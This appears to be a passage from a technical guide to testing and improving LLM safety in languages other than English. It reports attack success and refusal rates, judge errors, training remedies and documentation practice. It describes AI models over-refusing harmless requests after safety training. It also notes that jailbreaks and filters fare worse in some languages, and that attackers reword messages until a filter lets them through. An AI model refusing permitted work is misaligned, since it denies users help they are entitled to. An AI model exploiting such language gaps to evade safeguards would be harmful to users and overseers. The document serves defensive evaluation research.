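GPT-3.5 had about the same attack success rate in the African languages as in English, but it refused less than a third as often, and many of its other answers didn't address the prompt. The similar rate therefore doesn't show that it was as safe in those languages. Grok-4 gave fewer harmful answers in the African languages and also refused more often, which is much better evidence of safety.

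Deflection doesn't always mean that a model failed to understand the prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro deflected 21.9% of the English prompts, which it must have understood. A model can deflect by discussing a harmless side of the subject without refusing.

When a model avoids harmful answers because it misunderstands the prompts, it can give more of them as it improves. On Amharic prompts about local matters, Grok-3 deflected 50% of the time and gave harmful answers 13% of the time. The newer Grok-4.3 deflected 27% of the time and gave harmful answers 18% of the time.

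*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) found that three models, including Llama 3.3 70B, never refused a Yoruba prompt, although they refused many English ones. It recommends publishing comprehension rates next to any safety rate.

*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* examined answers that a judge had marked as not harmful. The models could fetch a web page before answering. When four small open models had to answer in Chinese or Hindi, 40% of those answers were genuine refusals, and 52% were unusable or declined because of the language. In Igbo and Swahili, the figures were 18% and 79%. For four commercial models, genuine refusals made up 77% to 91% of the answers in each of the four languages.

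A language model did this sorting, and nobody checked it by hand. Some vague answers that it counted as unusable may have been attempts to avoid helping. Not counting those answers as failures lowers the 52% to 35% and the 79% to 63%.

### A set of labels

Five labels are enough to keep these outcomes apart:

| Label | What happened | What it says about the model's safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | the answer helps with the harmful request, even if it starts with a warning | a failure, once a speaker has checked the prompt and the answer |
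| Refusal | the model declines because the request is harmful | good evidence of safety |
| Safe response | the model doesn't decline, but gives only harmless information on the subject | some evidence, if the model understood the request |
| Language failure | the model declines because of the language, misreads the request or writes nonsense | no evidence |
| Blocked | a separate filter stopped the request or the answer | evidence about the filter only |

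The shares add up to 100%, and testers can use them to calculate the harmful rate and following rate. Testers should record the language of each answer separately, because a refusal counts as a refusal even if it is in English.

Testers can check whether a model understood a request by asking it, in a separate conversation, to summarise the request in English. In *Disentangling Language Effects*, the four small models correctly summarised 99% of the harmful English requests but only 10% to 48% of those in four lower-resource languages. When they understood a request, excluding those about copyright, they gave harmful answers about as often as in English (71% against 68%). When they didn't, the rate fell from 64% in English to 54%. Misunderstanding therefore explains much of their apparent safety in those languages. The rate may have stayed as high as 54% because the models were also given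 an English web page with harmful content.

It's better to report results for all prompts first, and then for only the prompts the model understood. Translation affects which prompts a model understands, so those that remain after filtering may be the simplest ones, and may differ between languages. For this reason, *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), which measured how translating different parts of a prompt affects refusals, uses filtering only as a side check. Gemini recovered the content of 70% of the prompts, and keeping only those changed the estimated effect from 5.3 percentage points to 4.6 in Spanish and 6.0 in Chinese.

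### A joint test in ten languages

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by AI safety institutes and other government offices from Asia, Europe, Africa, Australia and Canada. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into nine languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (attempts to override a model's instructions).

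The institutes tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, one of which officially supports only English. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal, and speakers of each language reviewed its labels. On average, the reviewers rated 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's as acceptable. Results in other languages were within about 10 to 15 percentage points of those in English.

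The results also varied by type of harm, which the averages don't show. Both models did worse on privacy in English than in some other languages. Jailbreaking was usually the weakest area outside English. Attempts to override one model's instructions succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese, compared with 26.3% in English. For the other model, the rates were 33% in Japanese and 23% in English.

Some answers were acceptable only by accident. One French prompt told a model to avoid discussing space travel, then asked about the moon landing in a simple code. The model decoded the question wrongly, as one about the world's largest country, and so passed the test.

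The judge and the human reviewers disagreed much more often in some languages than in others:

| Language | Labels on which they disagreed |
| --- | --- |
| Cantonese, English, Malay, Swahili | 5% or less in each |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Japanese | 18.9% |

In an early summary, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) reported that the automatic results looked fairly similar across languages until reviewers found errors, especially in Telugu and Farsi. But Japanese has far more digital text than either, so a lack of text can't be the only cause.

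The disagreement rates aren't fully comparable across languages, because the Cantonese and Farsi tests left out jailbreaking, the category with the most disagreement in other languages. The French reviewers disagreed with the judge on about 3% of decisions about acceptability and about 8% of decisions about refusal, so the French figure may mostly reflect disputes over what counts as refusing. Reviewers could also see the judge's labels, which may have made them disagree less.

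The judge and the human reviewers disagreed most often about answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful content. The judge often accepted such answers. In Farsi, it also missed refusals that came after an explanation. The human labels weren't perfect either. Four Korean reviewers disagreed with each other in several cases, and reviewers sometimes changed their minds on a second reading.

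### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Japan's institute published detailed counts for 400 answers from each model:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unacceptable according to reviewers | 81 (20.3%) | 30 (7.5%) |
| Unacceptable according to the judge | 41 (10.3%) | 11 (2.8%) |
| Unacceptable answers that the judge missed | 40 | 19 |
| Acceptable answers that the judge marked unacceptable | 0 | 0 |

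The judge raised no false alarms but missed about half of Model 1's unacceptable answers and almost two thirds of Model 2's, so its rates were far too low. If s is the share of harmful answers that a judge catches and f is the share of harmless ones that it wrongly marks as harmful, then

true rate = (judge's rate − f) / (s − f).

For Model 1, s is 41/81, or about 51%, and f is zero. Dividing 10.3% by 51% gives the reviewers' figure of 20.3%. But the judge caught only 37% of Model 2's unacceptable answers, so applying Model 1's correction to Model 2 would give 5.4% instead of 7.5%. Testers therefore need a hand-labelled sample for each model as well as each language, including answers that the judge accepted.

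Akinode and colleagues also had three native speakers per language label the same answers. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the majority of the speakers.

| Judge | Amharic | Hausa | Igbo | Chichewa | Swahili | Yoruba |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 57.0% | 69.5% | 57.8% | 66.1% | 79.8% | 60.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 | 62.6% | 75.7% | 64.7% | 71.2% | 75.3% | 67.3% |
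| Claude Opus 5 | 60.1% | 73.6% | 67.1% | 67.6% | 72.0% | 69.0% |

These figures exclude answers on which all three speakers disagreed, which were probably the hardest to label. Agreement is lower than in the institutes' test partly because there were three labels instead of two. The newer judges did better on average, but still gave a different label from the speakers about 30% of the time.

Automatic judges have similar problems outside safety testing. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviews studies of these judges. One study found only weak agreement across languages, with an average kappa of about 0.3. Some others never compared their judge with people.

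### A formula for the causes of failure

Even with perfect labels, two attack success rates may not be comparable. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many claims about which system is safer rest on comparisons of unlike things. For instance, a model may have a higher rate because it was tested on harder prompts.

In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues tried to separate the causes with a method from educational testing. Exam designers use it to estimate a student's ability and a question's difficulty at the same time. The study had four steps:

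1. Take 315 harmful prompts in each of ten languages, from a public collection called MultiJail.
2. Put every prompt ten times to 61 model configurations. These were 16 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families, each with up to four settings for how random its answers are. This gave about 1.9 million answers.
3. Have GPT-5.2 score each answer from 5 (a safe refusal) to 1 (fully harmful), or 0 if it is irrelevant, incoherent or missing. Scores of 4 and 5 count as safe and scores of 1 to 3 as unsafe. The analysis treats the zeros, 0.7% of the total, as missing data.
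4. Fit a formula for the probability of a safe answer:

P(safe) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), where x = α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)].

| Symbol | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| θ | the model's general safety, or ability |
| δ | how much safer or less safe this model is in this language |
| β | the prompt's difficulty in English |
| γ | the language's difficulty for all models |
| τ | the extra difficulty of this prompt in this language |
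| α | discrimination, or how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones |

In English, δ, γ and τ are zero by definition. Suppose a model has an ability of 0.92, the average in the study, and a prompt has a difficulty of −2 and a discrimination of 1. Then x is 0.92 + 2 = 2.92, so the probability of a safe answer in English is 0.95.

Suppose the same prompt is translated into a language with a penalty γ of 0.3 and has a gap τ of 1 there. If δ is zero, x falls to 1.62 and the probability of a safe answer falls to 0.83. The chance of an unsafe answer more than triples, from 5% to 17%. The language penalty alone would raise it only to 7%, so most of the increase comes from the prompt's gap. A developer should check the prompt's translation before concluding that the model is unsafe in the language as a whole.

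The effect of the same gaps depends on the discrimination, α. At the study's average α of 2.72, the chance of an unsafe answer would rise from 0.04% to 1.2%.

If every prompt is harder in Swahili, the data alone can't show whether the language is difficult or each prompt has its own gap. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues used 40 prompts that behaved similarly across languages as fixed points and assumed that most gaps are close to zero.

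They tested the formula on answers they had left out of the fitting. They measured its accuracy as the probability that it rates a randomly chosen safe answer as more likely to be safe than a randomly chosen unsafe one. The formula scored 0.94, compared with 0.89 for using each prompt's average result in that language. It scored 0.88 in a language that was not in the fitting data. For a new family of models, though, the averages did better (0.86 against 0.83).

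The individual gaps are less certain. Using a different reference language considerably changed the list of the 100 largest gaps, so it is more useful for finding prompts to inspect than for measuring exactly how unsafe each prompt is.

### Why some models were least safe in English

Most surprisingly, 22 of the 61 configurations gave unsafe answers most often in English. These were all 16 configurations of Grok, all four of DeepSeek and two of Claude's five. Configurations of the same model behave similarly, so this is weaker evidence than 22 separate models would be. In a smaller analysis with one configuration per model, 6 of the 16 models were least safe in English.

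The difference was large for Grok and small for DeepSeek, whose overall rate of unsafe answers was about 3%. Grok's versions without step-by-step reasoning gave unsafe answers 35% of the time in English and 19% in Bengali. Its reasoning versions did so 10% of the time in English and 7% in Bengali.

**Incomprehension.** Grok might have looked safer in other languages because it didn't understand the prompts. To check this, the researchers used GPT-4.1 mini to flag answers that showed Grok hadn't understood the language. They then recalculated the rates without these answers or the requests that the service had blocked.

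| Language | Unsafe answers, original | Answers showing incomprehension | Unsafe answers, corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 22.0% | 0.6% | 22.3% |
| Javanese | 15.4% | 4.0% | 16.1% |
| Swahili | 14.7% | 1.8% | 15.0% |
| Bengali | 12.3% | 0.7% | 12.5% |

Failures to understand therefore explain very little of the difference. The check could miss subtle misunderstandings, because it counted an answer as genuine if the model engaged with the subject at all. But failures to understand would have to be several times as common as the check found to explain the gap between English and Javanese.

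**Translation.** Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated 945 translated prompts and found serious errors in 40 and smaller problems in another 66. Overall, translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, but bad translations caused some of the largest gaps. In Bengali, for example, a question about stealing a car became one about warming it up, and more than half of the answers counted as unsafe. A mistranslation can therefore make a model look either safer or less safe than it is.

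Well-translated prompts can also have large gaps. The speakers examined 30 perfectly translated prompts with extreme gaps and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. Some of these mentioned American institutions, and others sounded less threatening in the new language.

**English authorship.** People wrote the prompts in English, so the prompts may work better in English. Zhang and colleagues reply that if translation made the prompts strange to the models, the models should be less safe in other languages, not safer. This reply isn't convincing, since strange wording could also make a harmful request less effective. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern with prompts from *All Languages Matter*, but people wrote those in English too.

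Their better argument is that every model was given the same prompts, yet only some model families were least safe in English. The fact that the prompts were originally written in English can't alone explain that difference, although translated wording may affect families differently. They acknowledge that settling the question would take matched prompts written by people in each language.

Of the 61 configurations, 39 were least safe in a language other than English, so the result doesn't show that English is generally a riskier language for models.

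### Sampling error and repeated answers

If a model gives no harmful answers to 200 independent prompts, its true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as about 1.5%. When no answers are harmful, this upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of prompts. If 3 of 150 answers are harmful, the measured rate is 2%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 5.7%.

When every language has the same prompts, testers can compare two languages prompt by prompt. Only prompts with different results show which language is less safe. If seven prompts fail only in Spanish and one fails only in English, a difference that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time. With nine against one, the figure is 2%.

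Comparing many languages produces false alarms. Even if the English assistant were equally safe in all its languages, a developer who compared 22 of them with English at the usual 5% threshold should expect about one apparent difference. A surprising result in one language needs a second test with new prompts.

Models also don't always answer a prompt the same way. Zhang and colleagues cite Larsen (2025), who found that models switched between refusing and complying on 18% to 28% of prompts across attempts or settings. In Zhang and colleagues' own data, answers varied more in low-resource languages. Testing a prompt only once therefore doesn't reliably show whether it is dangerous.

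Repeated answers help less with the overall rate. Ten answers to each of 200 prompts give 2,000 answers, but answers to the same prompt tend to agree. If the correlation between them is 0.6, roughly the agreement that Zhang and colleagues found between settings of one model, the 2,000 answers are worth

2,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.6) ≈ 310 independent ones.

Testers can estimate the overall rate better by adding new prompts than by repeating old ones, but repeats are better for finding rare failures. If a prompt gets a harmful answer 10% of the time, one attempt will probably miss it, but ten attempts have a 65% chance of finding it, and an attacker can also try ten times. Testers should report the average rate per answer separately from the share of prompts that fail at least once. If one developer's average is compared with another's share after ten attempts, the second model will look much worse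 than it is.

### Testing the model apart from its filters

Many products add filters that block harmful requests to the model or harmful answers from it. These filters may work better in English too. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 4% of harmful requests in both English and Swahili, and a filter catches 90% of those answers in English but only 25% in Swahili. The product then gives harmful answers to 0.4% of harmful requests in English and 3% in Swahili, although the model is equally safe in both.

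A developer should run the same prompts on the model alone and then on the whole product, including any filters. If others can download the model, the result for the model alone matters more, because they may run it without filters.

Outside testers often can't switch the filters off. They can count blocked requests separately, as Zhang and colleagues did for Grok, and calculate the model's rate from the rest. But if the filter blocks the most harmful requests, the model will look safer than it is.

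### Tracing each failure

Once testers have the harmful answers, they can look for the cause of each one in four steps:

1. A speaker of the language reads the answer. If it isn't harmful, the judge made a mistake.
2. The speaker compares the prompt with the English original. If the meaning has changed, the fault lies in the translation.
3. The testers run the prompt ten times in each language. Frequent failures in both suggest a general weakness, and failures mainly in the other language suggest a problem with that language.
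4. In a separate conversation, the model summarises the request in English, to show whether it understood.

Suppose the English assistant's developer tests 150 harmful prompts in Bengali and the judge marks nine answers as harmful, a rate of 6%. A Bengali speaker then reads all 150 answers. One of the nine is really a refusal that describes the danger, and another answers a prompt that mistranslation had made harmless. The speaker also finds five harmful answers that the judge had marked as safe because they began with warnings. Without the mistranslated prompt, 12 of 149 answers are harmful, or 8%.

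Of the other 137 answers, 95 are refusals, 12 are safe responses and 30 are language failures. Without the language failures, 12 of 119 answers are harmful, or 10%.

The developer then repeats the 12 prompts. Four often fail in English too, two rarely fail in either language, and six fail mainly in Bengali. The assistant correctly summarises five of those six in English, so it understood these requests in Bengali and still didn't refuse them.

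## Reducing the risk in languages that fail

In the Bengali example, the English assistant failed on six requests mainly in Bengali, though it had understood five of them. Teaching it more Bengali probably wouldn't help much with those five, but safety training that covers Bengali might fix those failures. The remedy also depends on how the developer releases the model, because people who download the weights can run them without any added controls.

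### Removing other languages from the corpus

A model that can't understand Bengali can't help anyone with a harmful request in Bengali. To produce such a model, a developer would have to filter the corpus more strictly and repeat the pre-training, so a company that builds on someone else's model can't do this.

The removal would also have to be nearly complete, and filters always leave some text behind. Removing only part of a language's text could raise the risk if it left a model that was fluent in the language only partly competent in it. The retraining experiments by Briakou and colleagues and by Shao and colleagues didn't measure refusals. Olmo 3.1 32B still answered many translated harmful prompts despite its English filtering.

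If a developer removed the other languages from a model, users would lose translation and help with foreign documents, and a stricter filter would discard more text written in dialect. The removal persists in downloaded copies, but anyone with enough text in a removed language can teach it to the model again. After an open-weight release, the developer can't remove a language from copies that people already have.

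### Adding text in a weak language

More training text in a language helps if the model fails because it doesn't understand that language well enough to recognise harm, though the evidence for this is indirect. Yang and colleagues found that their classifier detected harmful Swahili requests better in models that knew more Swahili, but they didn't train any model on additional Swahili text.

Adding training text in the language helps its ordinary users most, and a small share of extra text should barely affect the model's English. For many languages, though, the necessary text doesn't exist. A developer who finds enough should add it before safety training or repeat the safety training afterwards, because learning a new language can weaken a model's existing refusals. If the more capable model then fails its safety tests, the developer can go back to the old version of a hosted product but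 can't recall an open model that has already been released.

### Safety training in 44 languages

*How I Aligned Your Model* also used its templates to make training data. It expanded 2,000 harmful English prompts, separate from the test prompts, into 44 languages. Harmful prompts paired with refusals made up about 10% of the training mix, harmless prompts paired with helpful answers made up 16%, and the rest was general instruction data.

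The team first fine-tuned each model on this mix, then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which shows a model two answers to the same prompt and makes the better one more likely. The table gives results on the HarmBench prompts. The last two columns show results on English tests.

| Model and stage | Attack success, other languages | Over-refusal, English | Over-refusal, other languages | Knowledge exam | School mathematics |
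| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apertus 8B, original | 10.3% | 20.8% | 10.3% | 61.6% | 63.3% |
| after fine-tuning | 3.0% | 10.2% | 13.4% | 60.1% | 50.3% |
| after DPO | 1.4% | 6.2% | 6.3% | 61.7% | 51.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B, original | 21.5% | 10.3% | 2.7% | 67.1% | 83.0% |
| after fine-tuning | 4.3% | 10.3% | 28.4% | 60.6% | 75.6% |
| after DPO | 2.9% | 10.1% | 19.8% | 62.3% | 76.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 15.9% | 6.4% | 4.5% | 72.0% | 84.0% |
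| after fine-tuning | 1.7% | 6.4% | 14.1% | 65.2% | 67.9% |
| after DPO | 2.0% | 5.8% | 5.3% | 63.6% | 68.5% |

Attack success fell sharply in all three models. Fine-tuning made them refuse more harmless requests in other languages, and DPO reversed much of that increase. For Apertus, 91% of the DPO pairs were about harmless prompts, so this stage mostly taught the model when not to refuse. Olmo still refused seven times as many harmless requests in other languages as it had originally, although some of the requests counted as harmless may not be.

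In English, none of the models ended up refusing more of these controls. However, Llama's refusal rate on OR-Bench, a separate set of harmless-looking requests, rose from 4.6% to 24.8%. The team's judge labeled about a fifth of those requests harmful, so many of the new refusals may have been correct.

The loss in mathematics, which was more than 15 points for Llama, is a more serious problem for an English product. The team suspects that its general instruction data caused the loss, and the Olmo results support this. When the team started from an earlier version of Olmo, which had been through only the developers' own fine-tuning, the mathematics score fell by 2.5 points, from 77.1% to 74.6%. The final version of Olmo ended up at about the same level, as if the extra training had undone what the developers' later stages had added. A developer might avoid this by including multilingual safety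 examples in its own post-training, but the team didn't test that with reinforcement learning.

The training also lowered attack success in 16 languages that it didn't include, from 11.0% to 2.3% for Apertus, from 15.1% to 3.3% for Olmo and from 16.0% to 2.1% for Llama. Developers may not need safety examples in every language, but they still need to test each language, because Olmo's rate in Amharic rose from 5.8% to 23.1% even though the training included Amharic. This may be because the original model rarely gave a usable answer in Amharic and the training taught it to.

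### How many languages to train in

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, compared choices of training languages. They built RefusEU, a dataset in 12 European languages that pairs each harmful prompt with a refusal and a harmful answer. They then used DPO to train Llama models whose refusal direction other developers had removed. The table shows average attack success rates in the six languages with more text (English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese) and the six with less (Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian).

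| Training languages | Training examples | 8B model, more text | 8B model, less text | 70B model, more text | 70B model, less text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English | 2,889 | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| The six with more text | 17,334 | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| All 12 | 34,668 | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

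The paper concludes that training in English alone isn't enough. This holds for the 70B model, which still gave harmful answers to 19.8% of prompts in Slovenian after English-only training. For the 8B model, training in all 12 languages gave the highest overall rate of harmful answers of the four options, at 3.5%, compared with 2.5% for English-only training. But English-only training made the 8B model much worse at answering in the user's language, with a drop of nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. The multilingual runs also had many more examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the languages.

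Training only in the language that fails looks like a poor choice. After training in Latvian alone, the 8B model gave harmful answers to 8.1% of Latvian prompts and 35% of English prompts. After training in English alone, it gave harmful answers to 6.2% of Latvian prompts.

English ability hardly changed. After training in all 12 languages, the 8B model scored 64.3% on an English knowledge exam, compared with 64.5% before, and the 70B model stayed at 80.9%.

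The main results don't include over-refusal, which matters because the preferred answer in every RefusEU example is a refusal, so nothing in the training discourages a model from refusing harmless requests. MSafeTemp tested a public Llama model trained on RefusEU and found an attack success rate of 0.0% in nine languages, including Thai and Javanese, which RefusEU doesn't cover. The safety training may have transferred very well to those two languages, or the model may refuse almost everything.

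### Teaching a model from its own English answers

Many models already refuse a request in English that they answer in Swahili. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, used this difference as a source of training data. Two copies of the same model receive the same harmful request:

1. The student sees the request only in, say, Bengali.
2. The teacher also sees the English original, with an instruction to reason in English and answer in Bengali.
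3. Training changes the student so that its probabilities for each next token move closer to the teacher's. The teacher stays fixed.

The method gives more weight to tokens where the teacher is confident and the student disagrees, since these often decide whether the answer is a refusal. Nobody has to write example answers in any language, but the method still needs well-translated prompts and a model that is already safe in English.

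Qin and colleagues trained on prompts from *All Languages Matter* in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, and tested in ten languages. Their attack success rate also counts unusable answers as failures. The self-distillation rows are for the version that trains on the teacher's answers.

| Model and training | Attack success, average | Attack success, English | Attack success, Swahili | Exam score, 15 languages |
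| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 8B, original | 21.7% | 13.7% | 94.9% | 64.7% |
| ordinary fine-tuning | 17.1% | 4.4% | 96.2% | 59.2% |
| self-distillation | 9.9% | 0.6% | 63.8% | 66.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, original | 21.2% | 2.5% | 69.5% | 48.2% |
| ordinary fine-tuning | 8.5% | 1.6% | 50.8% | 17.7% |
| self-distillation | 2.9% | 1.0% | 6.0% | 46.6% |

In Qwen3 8B, self-distillation cut the average rate of harmful or unusable answers by more than half, but the rate in Swahili stayed at 63.8% (57.1% unusable and only 6.7% harmful). Qin and colleagues found that the model reasoned safely in English and then failed to write proper Swahili, a problem that more safety training is unlikely to fix. Without Swahili, the average fell from 13.5% to 3.9%.

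Qwen3 8B's English exam scores rose from 74.4% to 77.3%. After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B's average exam score fell below the 25% expected from guessing. The main results here don't include over-refusal either.

The method's lead over its best competitors is less certain than its improvement on the original models. On a second set of prompts, with GPT-5.5 as the judge, an older distillation method scored 4.6%, between the scores of the new method's two versions (4.2% and 4.8%).

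A developer whose intended language isn't English may be able to use that language for the teacher. With Chinese as the teacher's language, Qwen3 8B averaged 10.7%, almost as good as with English.

### Adding a harm detector to the model

Yang and colleagues' method, LASA, also uses what a model already understands. It first trains the small classifier that detects harmful requests at the semantic bottleneck, while the model stays frozen. It then trains the model to take the classifier's result into account when answering. If the classifier detects harm, then before the answer, the system adds a sentence telling the model to refuse in the user's language.

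The classifier therefore keeps running whenever someone uses the model. With LASA, the average attack success rate across ten languages and two sets of prompts fell from 24.7% to 2.8% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 18.8% to 4.1% in Qwen2.5 7B. The best ordinary methods reached 4.4% and 7.0%, respectively. The largest gains were for Qwen2.5 7B in Swahili, where the rate on the harder set fell from 86% to 25%, compared with 56% for the best ordinary method. In Bengali, LASA was no better than some of the other methods on that set.

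Average scores on three English ability tests rose slightly, from 53.2 to 53.8 for Llama and from 55.7 to 56.3 for Qwen. The published results omit over-refusal, a notable gap because the method tells the model to refuse whenever a classifier is triggered. In a hand check of 200 answers, the automatic judge was right 96.5% of the time overall but only 80% in Swahili, where LASA's gains matter most.

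The results for LASA and self-distillation aren't comparable. Both papers tested the original Qwen2.5 7B in Swahili on MultiJail prompts but reported attack success rates of 56% and 99%. The main reason for the gap is probably that Yang and colleagues' judge could only label answers safe or unsafe, while Qin and colleagues counted nonsense as a failure.

Someone who downloads a LASA model can run it without the classifier. The retrained weights may still be safer than the original ones, but the published rates are for the weights and classifier together.

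### Translating requests before checking them

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and translate each request into English, the language in which the safety filter works best, before the filter checks it. The filter can then catch harmful requests in Swahili that it would otherwise miss. This can also help when a model answers requests in Swahili but doesn't refuse harmful ones.

An English filter can only catch harmful translated requests if the harm is still recognisable after translation. Suppose the filter catches 90% of harmful requests in English, and translation keeps the harm recognisable in 85% of harmful Bengali requests. It would then catch about 77% of the Bengali ones, plus any garbled ones that it happens to block. Translation errors can also make harmless requests look harmful. Translation also makes users wait longer for an answer, and an outside translation service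 would see their messages.

In a more thorough version, the model answers the English translation and the system translates the answer back. Krasnodębska and colleagues tested how this affects the quality of answers, but not their safety. They used 50 everyday prompts per language and had another model rate fluency and correctness. Translating through English improved the 8B models' answers in languages with less text and made little difference for the 70B models, so with a small model it could help users as well as make checking easier.

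Any added check needs testing in English too. One of the methods Qin and colleagues compared has a model review its own answer for harm. With Llama 3 8B, this method lowered the failure rate in Swahili from 69.5% to 14.3% but raised it in Thai from 10.8% to 42.5% and in English from 2.5% to 14.6%.

All of these checks are separate from the model's weights, so the developer of an open model can publish and recommend them but can't make anyone use them.

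### Declining unsupported languages

A hosted product can identify the language of each message and decline any in a language it doesn't support. The developer can add this check within days, so it is a useful stopgap while safety training is under way. The product should also check the language of its answers, since a user can write in English and ask for a reply in Bengali.

A classifier that blocks unsupported languages will also block some messages in English. Suppose that 2% of a million messages are in unsupported languages, and that the classifier detects 95% of these but mistakes 0.5% of English messages for another language. The product would block 19,000 foreign messages and 4,900 English ones, and let 1,000 foreign ones through. Many of the wrongly blocked messages would probably be short, in dialect or in a mix of languages. Attackers may have sent a disproportionate number of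 the 1,000 that get through, because they can keep rewording a message until it passes.

The developer can shut out fewer users by blocking only the languages that failed their safety tests. A speaker of each blocked language should write the message its users see. Krasnodębska and colleagues found that when gpt-oss-20b refuses, it almost always uses the same English sentence, which users who can't read English won't understand.

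A developer who releases a model's weights can't block a language. The developer could train the model to decline requests in that language, and downloaded copies would keep that training, but others could train the model to answer again. Mukherjee and colleagues also found that current models rarely decline, even when explicitly allowed to.

### Dialects and mixtures of English

An English product that blocks other languages can still receive prompts in Singlish, an English-based creole spoken in Singapore that draws on Chinese dialects, Malay and Tamil. Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) tested models on prompts built from Singlish forum posts in *Safe at the Margins*. Llama 3 8B gave toxic answers to 47.0% of the unsafe prompts, and SEA-Lion, a version of that model adapted for Southeast Asian languages, did so for 50.5%. The study had no matching prompts in standard English, so it doesn't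 show how much Singlish contributed to these rates.

Lim and colleagues then trained SEA-Lion on 25,000 Singlish examples, half safe and half unsafe. They compared fine-tuning, DPO and KTO. KTO learns from single answers labelled good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs of answers.

| Training | Toxic answers to unsafe prompts | Refusals of unsafe prompts | Refusals of safe prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
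| None | 50.5% | 9.3% | 0.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 9.8% | 98.5% | 1.2% |
| DPO | 7.4% | 92.7% | 69.4% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 8.1% | 99.4% | 24.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then KTO | 8.7% | 99.6% | 1.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then KTO on unsafe prompts only | 8.4% | 99.3% | 30.6% |

The paper's abstract claims a 99% reduction in toxicity, but a fall from 50.5% to 8.7% is a reduction of 83%. The true reduction may be larger. If the best model refused 99.6% of unsafe prompts and gave toxic answers to 8.7%, at least 8.3% of its answers must have been counted as both refusals and toxic, perhaps because the toxicity classifier flagged refusals that repeated offensive words.

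The last column shows why safety training needs harmless examples. After DPO training on only the unsafe prompts, the model refused most of the safe ones. KTO training on only unsafe prompts caused the same problem, so the choice of data mattered more than the method. RefusEU has no harmless prompts either, which is a good reason to measure over-refusal in any model trained on it.

Fine-tuning followed by KTO lowered scores on a set of general English tests by 2.9% on average. But it also reduced the share of toxic answers on a separate English test from 19.5% to 5.9%, so training on a local variety can make a model safer in standard English too.

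### Choosing a remedy

The table matches remedies to the causes of failure that testers find. Changes to the weights remain when someone downloads the model, although others can remove them with further training.

| Diagnosed cause | Remedy | What to measure afterwards | With open weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The judge or the prompt's translation was wrong | correct the test and leave the model alone | the corrected attack success rate | same |
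| The model often fails in English too | more safety training in English, then new tests in every language | over-refusal and ability in English | works |
| The model understands the request but doesn't refuse | safety training in several languages, with harmless examples, or self-distillation | over-refusal in each language, mathematics in English | works |
| The same, but ordinary safety training doesn't carry over | LASA | over-refusal, and results without the classifier | users can leave out the classifier |
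| The model only partly understands a language worth supporting | more text, then safety training again | following rate and harmful rate | works, but the developer can't withdraw the new ability |
| The model only partly understands a language with few users | decline the language in the product | blocked English messages, harmful messages that get through | impossible to enforce |
| The filter misses harm that it catches in English | translate requests before the filter checks them | missed harm and false alarms in each language | users can leave out the filter |
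| The model fails in a dialect or a mixture of languages | safety training on real examples, harmful and harmless | refusals of harmless requests in the dialect and in standard English | works |
| A new corpus contains a language that the product doesn't need | stricter filtering before pre-training | ability in that language, loss of dialect | works, but others can add the language again |

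## Stating language limits in a model's documentation

Once the English assistant's developer has tested and repaired it, outsiders know only what the documentation tells them about its languages. A company that builds a product on the assistant has to decide which languages to offer, test or block. It needs five kinds of information:

| Information | What to include | What can go wrong without it |
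| --- | --- | --- |
| Training text | tokens or share for each language, how the developer counted them, errors found by hand | nobody outside can tell which untested languages the model may have learned |
| Ability | the test, the score in each language, the score expected from guessing | a model that doesn't understand a language looks safe in it |
| Safety | harmful answers and refusals of harmless requests in each language, number of prompts, whether filters were on | readers take silence for a pass |
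| Support | the languages the developer stands behind | nobody knows who is responsible for a failure |
| Unknowns | languages and kinds of use that nobody has tested | readers can't tell "not tested" from "not published" |

Developers often don't say what information they lack. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) advise them to state when information is missing or doesn't apply, because a blank field could mean either.

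### How a single list misleads

If a model card has only one list of languages, readers have to guess what the list means. For the English assistant, the card could list the 31 languages in the training text, the 23 that the assistant understands well enough to need safety tests (all of which the developer has tested), or only English, the one supported language.

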